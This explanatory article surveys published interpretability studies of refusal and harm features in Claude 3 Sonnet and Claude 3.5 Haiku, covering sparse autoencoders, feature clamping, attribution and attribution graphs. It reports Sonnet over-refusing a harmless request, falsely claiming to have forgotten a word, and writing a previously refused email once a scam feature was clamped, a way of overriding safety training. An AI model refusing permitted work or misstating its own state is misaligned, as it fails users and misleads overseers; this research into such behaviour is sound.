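# What AI developers have published about refusal and harm features inside their own models

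## What refusal is and how researchers look for it inside a model

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines a request, either because it treats the request as harmful or because it cannot answer. Large language models are programs that produce text one piece at a time, and the companies that sell them train them to refuse requests for, say, a nerve agent recipe. Users can see the reply, but the computation behind it is a long series of unlabelled numbers. A few developers have published studies of that computation in models they built and sold. The two main studies come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched Claude 3 Sonnet for internal signals that correspond to particular subjects, including dangerous ones. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language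 Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces a refusal.

### From a pretrained model to one that refuses

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a network over large amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. The resulting model continues text plausibly and has little tendency to refuse. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the sport played by someone named Michael Batkin, leaving out the usual chat formatting so that the model would behave much as a pretrained one does. The model guessed pickleball. When they asked the same question in chat format, it apologised and said it could find no sports figure of that name.

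The difference comes from fine-tuning, the second stage. The developer adjusts the weights again, this time on conversations between a user and an assistant, to make good replies more probable. Safety fine-tuning makes the model more likely to decline harmful requests. No programmer writes a rule for refusing into the network. Training changes the weights in whatever way produces the wanted replies, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those changes produced.

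Fine-tuned models tend to refuse in stock phrases, which helps researchers study refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually starts its refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues could treat the first word, "I", as a stand-in for the initial decision to refuse, and investigate what made that word probable.

Refusing a request for bomb-making instructions takes several abilities. The model needs some internal record that explosives are dangerous, which it can pick up in pretraining from histories, thrillers and safety manuals. It also has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject, such as a question about who invented dynamite. Then it has to produce the refusal, by making the words of an apology more probable than the words of an answer. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It may have plenty of information about poisons and still help a poisoner,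 or it may turn down a harmless question because of one violent-sounding word, an error that researchers call over-refusal. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that pretraining supplies many separate categories of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a more general signal for harmful requests, which sets off the refusal.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Claude, like most current language models, is a transformer. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, including the markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. It outputs one new token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next step.

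Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so in "tell me how to make one" the position of "one" can receive information about the thing mentioned earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a number from the vector there, and together they produce a new vector.

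Neither part replaces what was there before. Each adds its output to the token's vector, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write as

vector after layer l = vector after layer l−1 + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the vector that each token carries through the model, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Because layers only add to it, an early layer's output stays available to much later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, including the first word of a refusal.

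What researchers find depends on which token they examine. Zhao and colleagues worked with the chat versions of three open models with seven or eight billion weights each (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2). They compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, after the closing markers. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that a model went on to accept mostly resembled the harmful requests it refused. At the end of the whole input, the same requests resembled harmless ones that it had answered. An internal sign of harm can therefore be present in these models even when they comply. The comparison uses average similarity to two cluster centres, with a cut-off of zero that Zhao and colleagues admit may not be the right one. In Llama 2, the signs of refusal emerged only in later layers.

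### Concepts as directions

To find refusal inside a model, researchers look for directions in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Single neurons are a poor guide because most respond in several unrelated contexts, and any one concept involves many neurons.

Two hypotheses motivate the search. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each meaningful concept as a direction, so a token whose vector extends far along the "bridge" direction has a lot to do with bridges. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but it can hold far more that are almost at right angles. Their overlap causes some interference, which is tolerable as long as few concepts matter on any one token.

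A feature, in this field, is a direction in a model's activations, found by a trained dictionary, that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. Researchers usually choose the name by looking at the passages that activate the feature most, and the name can be wrong. Templeton and colleagues call the underlying theory pragmatically useful but say it "still isn't that tested". They think it quite plausible that some concepts occupy curved, higher-dimensional shapes that no single direction captures.

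### The sparse autoencoder

The dictionary in the Sonnet study is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers train the SAE on activations recorded from the language model, without changing the language model's weights.

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes how active each feature i is:

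fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned vector that measures how far x points in a certain direction, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ gives the direction of feature i, and c is a constant. Training minimises the average, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

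The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term penalizes activity, which pushes the SAE to leave most features at zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because otherwise training could reduce it by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, without changing the reconstruction. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the features should represent. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had about 34 million features and was trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet.

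A toy version fits in two dimensions. Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers per token, and the dictionary has three features, each with a direction of length 1:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Cooking | (1, 0) |
| Chemistry | (0, 1) |
| Crime | (−0.6, −0.8) |

Suppose the encoder uses the same three vectors, with every offset at −0.5 and c at zero. For a token with x = (0.2, 3.0), the chemistry value is 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. The cooking value is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the crime value is −3.02, so both become zero. The reconstruction is (0, 2.5), which misses x by (0.2, 0.5), so the squared error is 0.29. With λ at 0.1, the penalty adds 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25, for a loss of 0.54.

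The chemistry feature's activation is 2.5, but the vector extends 3.0 in that direction. Real SAEs have a similar fault called shrinkage, in which the penalty makes them systematically underestimate activations. Templeton and colleagues believe this hurts performance significantly.

The toy example also shows why superposition needs sparsity. If a token has two units of chemistry and two of crime, its vector is (−1.2, 0.4). The SAE then computes 0.4 − 0.5 for each concept, sets both negative results to zero, and misses both concepts. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. With many more dimensions, they can be much closer to right angles, so they overlap less.

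### Clamping a feature

Clamping means fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value while the model runs, to see how its output changes. Clamping the crime feature to 5 on the first toy token changes the reconstruction from (0, 2.5) to 2.5 × (0, 1) + 5 × (−0.6, −0.8), which is (−3.0, −1.5). Templeton and colleagues then add the original error back unaltered, which here gives (−2.8, −1.0), the original vector plus five units of the crime direction. The later layers run on this new vector. If the researchers had passed on the reconstruction alone, they would also have removed everything the SAE fails to capture, and could not have told which change altered the reply.

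Researchers can also ablate a feature, which means clamping it to zero to remove its contribution. In the toy example, clamping chemistry to zero leaves (0.2, 0.5), so half a unit of chemistry remains in the error. Ablation can therefore understate how much a model depends on a concept.

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping a feature's activation at every token position, expressing the clamped value as a multiple of the highest activation they had recorded for that feature. They typically tried multiples between −10 and 10, and usually had to go outside the range they had observed in ordinary text to get interesting effects. They suspect this is because related features normally rise together, whereas a clamp changes only one. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

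### Active, predictive and causal features

A feature is active when its value on a token is above zero. Its activity reflects the input but may not affect the output. A feature is predictive when its activity correlates with a certain output over many prompts. If a model refuses most questions about poisons, a toxicology feature will predict refusal even if a different feature, activated by the same questions, causes the refusals. To show that a feature is causal, a researcher has to change its value and see the output change.

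Templeton and colleagues took one feature through these stages. It activated on programming mistakes in several languages, from misspelt variable names to division by zero, but did not activate on misspellings in ordinary English. This showed only that the feature responded to errors in code. They then clamped it to a high value on a correct program, and the model produced an error message that the program would not have caused. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value on a faulty program, the model gave the output that the program would have produced without the fault.

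Testing every active feature this way is slow, since each ablation takes its own run of the model. A quicker method, attribution, estimates each effect by multiplying the feature's activity by the rate at which one word's score, relative to another's, would change with a small move of the residual stream along the feature's direction. Templeton and colleagues checked this on two prompts, one of which asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers ranked 70th by activity and the one for California 97th, yet both were among the five features whose ablation most affected the answer, "Sacramento". Across the two prompts, attribution correlated with the effect of ablation at about 0.81, and activity alone at 0.12. Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked, so the exact figures are weak evidence, but the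 gap is wide enough to show that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its importance.

Clamping also has limits as evidence. If forcing a feature to ten times its normal maximum changes a reply, then the later layers can respond to that direction, but they may not rely on it at ordinary strength on an ordinary prompt. Removing the feature on an ordinary prompt is the better test of whether they do.

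A linear probe is an older tool, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. Researchers must choose the property beforehand and label examples of it, whereas an SAE finds features without labels. A probe by itself only predicts, but researchers can also use its direction to steer a model. Templeton and colleagues compared steering with such directions to steering with SAE features on seven concepts for which the features had already worked. Directions computed from one or a few examples did about as well as the features on two concepts and failed on five, including one related to making methamphetamine. This choice of concepts favoured the features, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler method might match or beat them if given more examples.

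### Why only the developer can do this on a closed model

All of these methods require reading a model's activations, and clamping also requires changing them partway through a computation. A company that sells a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers can only exchange text with the model. Anthropic confirms in its plain-language summary of the Sonnet study that users cannot manipulate its models in this way. It adds that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards by much simpler means than clamping features, which is a reason for caution about wider access.

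Independent researchers therefore mostly study refusal in models whose weights are public, as Zhao and colleagues did. Others used such models to trace refusal to a single direction. Outsiders studying closed models depend on what the developer releases. Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some plots, citing safety and competition. An outsider could send the published prompts to the model and compare the replies, but could not repeat any of the clamping experiments.

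Even the prompts from these studies are now hard to rerun. Both models were in commercial use when Anthropic published the studies, on 21 May 2024 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 27 March 2025 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Sonnet from its own platforms on 21 July 2025 and Haiku on 19 February 2026, and requests to retired models fail. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights but acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative work. The Sonnet and Haiku lines have since each reached version 5.5, and Anthropic's *Announcements* lists two more capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, introduced on 9 November 2026.

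## Features for harmful subjects in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders, which had so far worked on small models, would find meaningful features in a large commercial one. They describe two experiments on refusal in only a few lines of a long paper. In one, they looked for the feature that did most to make Claude 3 Sonnet answer "cannot" to a question about making an illegal drug. In the other, they forced a feature for scam emails to a high value, and the model wrote an email that it had previously refused to write. The conclusions that can be drawn from these results depend partly on which features the autoencoders were able to find.

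### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team trained three SAEs of different sizes on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the middle because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layers, so training on it takes less compute. It also sums the output of every earlier layer, so it should combine the parts of a concept spread across several of them. If later layers also contribute to the concept, an SAE trained at the middle layer can't recover all of it.

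| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Working features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A dead feature is one that was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many live features. In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The error term therefore held up to 35% of the variance, which could include part of what drives a refusal.

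Three hundred active features is a lot by some standards. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, cited a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 for most models. Joseph Bloom replied that the true number might just be very high. The design of the SAEs could also be improved. Anthropic's interpretability team has reported a significant benefit from two other kinds of SAE, one of which keeps a fixed number of features on each token.

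For refusal, the SAEs' training text matters more than their design. They were trained on text similar to Sonnet's pretraining data, which included no conversations between a user and an assistant. Sonnet had already been fine-tuned, but it was processing documents rather than answering users. A feature that activates only when a user asks for something harmful would rarely have appeared, so the SAEs had little chance to learn it. The passages that the team used to interpret features came from two public text collections that also lacked such conversations. Templeton and colleagues count the missing conversations among the study's superficial limitations, and they find it encouraging that the features still worked in conversations and even on images.

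The dictionaries can also miss rare subjects. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They derived a rough rule from how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in text. A dictionary with N working features is more likely than not to have a feature for a concept that appears at least once in about N tokens. For the largest dictionary, that means once in about 12 million tokens, and an obscure poison may well appear less often. The model could still represent the poison through a combination of broader features, so a missing feature does not mean the model knows nothing about the poison. Templeton and colleagues think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They say that finding every feature by this method would take much more computation than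 training the model did.

### How the team searched

There were millions of features, too many to read through, so the team searched for the ones they wanted. The simplest way was to give the model a prompt about a subject and see which features were most active on the important words. A Claude model wrote short labels for the features, which made it easier to see what each one was about.

The most active features were often about punctuation or grammar, so the team used sets of prompts. They kept only features that were active on every prompt about the subject and discarded those that were also active on contrasting prompts. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts. To find a feature for insecure code, they fitted a linear classifier to the features' activity on a small collection of secure and vulnerable programs. They also looked at features with directions close to that of a feature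 they had already found.

All of these methods find features that are active when a particular subject appears in the input. For refusals, the team also used attribution, the quick estimate of how much each feature affects the model's choice of next word, and found the feature behind "cannot" this way.

A targeted search can show that a feature exists, but not how many features for dangerous subjects a model has, or whether the ones found are the ones the model relies on most.

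### Drugs, weapons, scams and hate

Most of the harm-related features that Templeton and colleagues found are harm-concept features, meaning that each is for a particular dangerous or abusive subject and is active on ordinary text about it. An appendix lists 31 features under the headings of toxicity, dangerous or criminal behaviour, and weapons of mass destruction, and a few related ones under other headings.

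| Subject | Examples from the appendix |
|---|---|
| Drugs | How people make illegal drugs; chemicals used in making drugs and explosives |
| Weapons | Bomb-making and terrorist tactics; how easily people can obtain weapons; steps in building a nuclear weapon |
| Scams | The contents of scam and spam emails; phishing |
| Hate | Ethnic slurs; slurs about sexual orientation; racist claims about crime |
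| Biological weapons | Bioterrorism; viruses altered to spread more easily; accidental releases |
| Harm in general | Violence, illegality, discrimination and sexual content together |

Claude wrote most of the feature descriptions, and they are imprecise. Templeton and colleagues say in the main text that one feature relates to the production of biological weapons, but its description in the appendix is "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons". Anyone using the feature to catch dangerous requests would need to know which description is accurate, because a newspaper article can discuss the threat without helping anyone produce a weapon.

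Several features often concern the same subject. The list has one feature for biological weapons from the smallest dictionary and at least seven for biological weapons or engineered viruses from the largest. Templeton and colleagues find that larger dictionaries generally split broad features into narrower ones, which they call feature splitting. In their example, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. They do not trace whether the biological-weapon features split too, but if they did, clamping one of them to zero would leave the related features unchanged.

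None of the 31 descriptions mentions a user's request or a refusal. The feature closest to refusal is elsewhere in the appendix, in a group about the model's idea of itself. It represents the idea of AI systems that answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and reject inappropriate requests. Going by that description, it is active on text about chatbots, and Templeton and colleagues report no test of whether it affects what Sonnet refuses.

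The features are active on both discussions and examples of a subject. A feature for security flaws, for instance, is active on general discussion of such flaws and on code that contains them. The team is optimistic about this because a dictionary that has learned from abstract discussion of a danger might also detect a real case. It is less helpful for explaining refusal, which depends on distinguishing discussions from examples.

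When the team clamped these features, Sonnet produced more content related to their subjects. With a feature for software backdoors clamped high, it wrote code containing a backdoor, but added explanatory comments and named a variable socket_backdoor, which someone trying to sabotage a program would be unlikely to do. With a feature for awareness of gender bias in the professions clamped to five times its maximum, Sonnet completed a sentence about a nurse with "she", then explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession. In both cases, clamping the feature seems to have brought up the topic more than an intention to cause harm.

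### The feature behind "cannot"

For the attribution experiment, the team gave the model a user's question about how to synthesize methamphetamine, followed by the first word of a reply, "I". They then looked for the features that did most to make the next word "cannot".

A feature's attribution is its activity times the rate at which it moves the score of "cannot" relative to a baseline. The baseline can be the score of one other word or the average over all words, but which was used here is not specified. In an invented example, a drug feature with an activity of 8 and a rate of 0.1 would get an attribution of 0.8, while a harm feature with an activity of 3 and a rate of 0.5 would get 1.5 and rank higher.

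The highest-ranked feature was active on texts about a range of harmful subjects, including drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. It ranked highest even though the question was about one particular drug and the team had a feature for developing methamphetamine, which they used in another experiment. The result suggests that halfway through the model, Sonnet had already placed the question in a broad category of harm, and that this category contributed more to "cannot" than any narrower subject did. That would fit the arrangement Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

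But the evidence for this is thin. Templeton and colleagues report the feature's rank but not the size of its attribution, so the second-ranked feature's attribution may have been nearly as large. They also report no ablation for this prompt. Attribution agreed well with ablation on the two prompts where they compared the two methods, but neither prompt involved a refusal.

The team also didn't compare the methamphetamine prompt with a related one, as it did for the question about the capital of Kobe Bryant's state. When it asked about his team's biggest rival instead, the features for California and Los Angeles lost most of their effect, as they should have. A similar test here would have used a question about methamphetamine that Sonnet was willing to answer, such as how to treat addiction. If the harm feature had been just as active on that question, it would be tracking the mention of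 a drug, and something else would determine whether Sonnet answered or refused.

The team also started the reply with "I", which further limits what the result shows. Sonnet tended to open its refusals with "I cannot", so supplying the "I" may have made a refusal more likely.

Templeton and colleagues do not identify the feature or link to its examples, which they describe as "rather unpleasant". Their appendix lists a feature from the smallest dictionary for mentions of harm and abuse, including drug-related harm, credit-card theft and the sexual exploitation of minors. This seems to be the same feature, but they do not confirm it. Either way, they interpreted the feature from ordinary text and not from conversations, so they could not have seen from those examples whether it was also a harmful-request feature, one that is active when a user asks for something harmful, whatever the kind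 of harm.

### The scam email that Sonnet had refused to write

In the clamping experiment, the team asked Sonnet to write an email requesting that someone send money to the user. Sonnet refused, replying that such an email would be unethical and potentially illegal without a legitimate reason, and that obtaining money by deception is fraud. The team then clamped the scam-email feature to ten times its highest recorded activation and repeated the request. This time Sonnet wrote the email, an urgent appeal for a million dollars to cover an unexplained emergency.

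Templeton and colleagues present this as a case of a feature overcoming Sonnet's harmlessness training, and in a sense it is, because Sonnet was already able to write the email and one change to its activations was enough to make it do so. But they tried a single request and print a single reply for each condition. They do not say how often the clamp works, how many requests it works on, or how strong it must be.

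The request was also arguably harmless, since people write to relatives for money, charities write to donors, and freelancers chase unpaid invoices. It didn't mention deception, so Sonnet's refusal looks like over-refusal. In its plain-language summary, Anthropic says that Claude normally refuses to "generate a scam email" and that the clamp overcame this. This claim is stronger than the published example supports, because the user never asked for a scam. It may be easier to push a model into complying with a reasonable request it has refused than with a dangerous one.

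The hardest result to explain is that Sonnet complied when the team strengthened a feature for scam content by clamping it. The feature is active when the model reads a scam email, and Anthropic presumes that it helps Claude recognise such emails and warn people about them. If recognising a scam leads to a refusal, strengthening the feature should have made Sonnet refuse more firmly. In the drug experiment, a feature for harmful content did favour "cannot".

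The two results can be reconciled. At ordinary strength, a harm-concept feature may contribute to a refusal, while at ten times its maximum it may swamp everything else. The clamp applied at every token position, including the point where the reply begins, so the later layers received a very strong signal that the text was a scam email. This made the words of a scam email more probable than those of an apology. In this account, nothing switched the refusal off. Alternatively, the clamp may have disrupted whatever computation produces refusals. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

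A control might have shown whether the effect on refusal is specific to the scam feature. When the team clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They do not report what happens if someone asks for the email requesting money while that feature is clamped. If Sonnet stopped refusing and wrote about the bridge, the scam feature's effect would seem much less specific. Another test could show whether clamping the scam feature also stops Sonnet from refusing unrelated requests, such as the one about methamphetamine.

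The team could have run two more direct tests but reports neither. One would clamp the general harm feature to zero on the drug question to see whether the model still refuses. The other would raise the feature on an innocent question to see whether the model then refuses.

The clamp also pushed the feature far outside its natural range, as most of the study's clamps did, so the result is poor evidence about how Sonnet uses the feature when it handles an ordinary email.

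Goyal and Daumé, at the University of Maryland, point out that researchers seldom test whether steering changes only the property it is meant to change. They divide the question into whether the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities, whether closely related behaviour stays the same, and whether that related behaviour also stays the same on unfamiliar inputs. Their case study is steering against over-refusal, which is close to what the scam clamp did. Templeton and colleagues publish no such measurements for the scam feature.

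Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Performance Gap* that feature steering substantially degrades a model's performance even when it controls the target behaviour. Anthropic returned to the Sonnet features in *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), a more systematic study of social bias, and described its experiments from May as qualitative. Steered versions of Sonnet gave fewer biased answers but performed worse. Neither study reports whether clamping the scam feature degraded Sonnet's performance.

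### A hate feature at twenty times its maximum

Templeton and colleagues also clamped a feature related to hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum. Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and condemnation of what it had just written, calling itself biased and saying that it should be removed from the internet. The researchers found this unnerving, partly because the self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". They stress that the model would not necessarily produce such text normally, since the clamp forces it to do something it was trained to resist strongly.

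The alternation may have a more ordinary explanation. Once Sonnet had written something hateful, that text became part of the input for its next words. This could have triggered the response to hateful text that it had learned in training, while the clamp kept pulling it back to the subject. If so, Sonnet could still recognise the abuse while the clamp was making it write more. This explanation is a guess, because there is only one transcript and the team did not look at which other features were active during the self-criticism. It does fit the idea that the scam clamp added content without removing the model's disposition to object.

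### Features against a simpler method

Researchers can steer a model without training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They collect a few examples of a concept and a few contrasting ones, subtract the average activations on the contrasting examples from those on the concept examples, and add the difference to the residual stream while the model runs. It is fair to claim that SAE features are worth the effort only if they outperform this method.

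In their comparison on seven concepts, Templeton and colleagues computed each steering vector at the last token, in the same middle layer, from roughly the one or two examples needed to find the feature. They then adjusted the vector's strength by hand, lowering it when Sonnet produced nonsense and raising it when nothing changed.

| Result | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Both methods steered the model about equally well | Gender bias, agreement |
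| Only the SAE feature steered it usefully | Secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI, developing methamphetamine |

The team chose concepts on which the features had already worked, judged the outputs by eye, and adjusted the strengths unsystematically. They also limited the simpler method to a handful of examples, whereas researchers studying refusal in open models usually average over large sets of prompts.

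Their case for features rests more on convenience and discovery. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute but only has to be done once, after which one or a few well-chosen prompts are typically enough to find a feature. The simpler method requires a new set of examples for each concept. An SAE can also turn up a concept no one had thought to look for. In one test, Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, and the team noticed that a feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When they clamped the feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and said it could not forget. None of the seven comparisons measured refusal, so they don't show which method would be better at finding what controls it.

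### Caveats and criticism

Templeton and colleagues write that the study does not show any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful. They were not surprised to find features for dangerous subjects, because pretraining text is full of crime and violence and jailbroken models were already known to produce harmful content. They were more interested in when the features become active. They next wanted to study, among other things, which features activate during jailbreaks, and which have to be active or inactive before Claude will give advice on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

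The team also admits that it had no direct way to judge a dictionary of features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, which is only a proxy for whether people can interpret them. In an abstract added to the May 2026 preprint, two years after the original web version, the team acknowledges that it lacked rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

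In *EIS XIII*, published the same day as the study, Casper (2024) praised the experiments as brilliant but thought the study had relied on "cherry-picked proofs of concept". About two weeks earlier, he had published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve, and by his count it fulfilled three. He credited it with identifying specific features relevant to safety, but argued that it had not found and removed a harmful behaviour in competition with other methods. He was beginning to worry that Anthropic's interpretability work was better explained as "safety washing", a way of looking good on safety, than as practical safety research.

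Casper and the Anthropic team largely agree about usefulness, since the team had made much the same concession. They differ more over how Anthropic presented the work. In the discussion under Casper's post, Zack M. Davis asked whether the steering examples counted as a practical task. Casper replied that a proper test would begin with a list of changes decided in advance, and would compare SAEs with fine-tuning and other ways of altering a model. He conceded that a fair comparison would be hard, because an SAE needs so much computation before anyone can use it. His objection applies to the scam email, because the team chose an example that worked and did not compare it with any other method.

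Chris Leong defended the study, arguing that someone had to find out whether the method works on large models, and that independent researchers couldn't do this, though they could run many of the missing experiments. This argument seems right, at least for the SAEs. It is weaker for the two refusal experiments, because they required access to Sonnet and Anthropic could easily have repeated them on a few hundred prompts.

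*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the passages that activate them most. Its author, who had also worked on SAEs, estimated by eye from a published graph that at least 90% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations were weak, and that the text behind them was typically irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about a thousand activating passages matched each of four features' descriptions. They too found that weak activations matched less well, but they point out that the strongest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour.

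Weak activations could still matter for features on harmful subjects. Aaron Scher, commenting on Casper's post, found a passage plainly about AI destroying other technology among the weakest activations of a feature for the dangers of AI. If weak activations include both irrelevant and highly relevant passages, no threshold will separate them well. The rating exercise covered four features with straightforward meanings, such as the bridge and brain science, and the study gives no ratings for the features on drugs, weapons or scams.

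*Comments* also checks whether different dictionaries find the same features. It takes the 22 safety-related features that the appendix lists from the smallest dictionary, looks for related ones listed from the largest, and finds matches for seven. It concludes that the method does not find a consistent set of features. That conclusion goes too far, because the appendix is a selection, and a feature missing from the list may still be in the dictionary. The matching also depends on judgement. *Comments* finds no counterpart for the feature on harm and abuse, which resembles the feature behind "cannot", but another reader might have accepted a listed feature from the largest dictionary for violence, malice, threats and "explicit negative acts".

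Anthropic later addressed some of these gaps. In its *Circuits Updates* for August 2024, three team members described tests of how interpretable a dictionary's features are. Better scores for individual features would still not explain how a harm feature leads to the word "cannot", because the SAEs covered only one layer and did not show what happens between that layer and the reply. Anthropic acknowledged in its summary that knowing a model's representations does not explain how the model uses them, and that the researchers still had to find the circuits these features belong to.

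## How attribution graphs trace a computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An attribution graph is a diagram that shows which features influenced other features and the output, for one prompt and one output token. Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study the steps between a feature in the middle of the model and the first word of the reply, which the Sonnet experiments had left out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs. Many of its tests of the method used 18L, a small research model with 18 layers.

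### A dictionary that imitates the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder cannot show how one feature produces another at a later layer, because the vector passes through MLP layers in between. The neurons in those layers respond non-linearly, so the effect of one feature depends on everything else in the vector.

A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP layer itself. It reads the vector that enters the layer and predicts the layer's output as a sum of a few features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used this design to follow circuits through MLP layers, and Ameisen and colleagues built on its approach. Their version is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the activations of the features that read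 there are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

and the predicted MLP output at layer l is

ŷₗ = D(1→l) a₁ + D(2→l) a₂ + … + D(l→l) aₗ

The encoder Eₗ holds the direction that each feature reads, and D(k→l) holds the vectors that the features at layer k write to layer l. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

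Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here yₗ is the real MLP output, dᵢ is everything feature i writes joined into one long vector, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose.

The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers. The team trained it on about 16 billion tokens, mixing pretraining text with fine-tuning data so that it could learn features that are active only in conversations. The Sonnet dictionaries were unlikely to learn such features. The Haiku CLT had an average of 235 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest CLT for 18L did better, with an error of about 11.5% and 88 active features.

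Paths through the graphs are shorter because each CLT feature can write to many layers. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and a dictionary trained separately on each layer needs a new feature each time. On a prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. For one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

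### A replacement model for one prompt

Researchers can replace the model's MLP layers with the outputs that a trained CLT predicts for them. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. For 18L, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team made the test fairly hard by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, errors build up from layer to layer, and a model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular reply.

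The team therefore adapts the general replacement model to each prompt, creating a local replacement model. At every layer and token position, the team adds back the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation. The team also fixes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position takes from each earlier one, at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. It does the same with the normalisation factors that rescale the vectors inside the model.

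After these corrections, the local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve near one point, which can be exact at that point and wrong further away.

### Computing an edge

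A graph contains four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. The edges between them represent direct effects. With attention and normalisation fixed, and with transcoder features in place of the MLPs, each direct effect is linear, so the formula for the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is simple:

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

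w(s→t) = Σₗ dₛ(l) · J(l) · eₜ

In these formulas, aₛ is the activation of the source, dₛ(l) is the vector it writes at layer l, and eₜ is the direction the target reads. The matrix J(l) describes how the fixed attention heads and the residual stream carry a vector from the source's position at layer l to the target's position and layer. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's.

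As an example with invented numbers, suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and a "Dallas" feature at layer 3 has an activation of 4. A "Texas" feature at layer 5 reads the same token position in the direction (0.6, 0.5). No attention head is involved, so J leaves the vectors unchanged.

| Layer | Vector that "Dallas" writes | Product with (0.6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.35 |
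| 4 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.07 |

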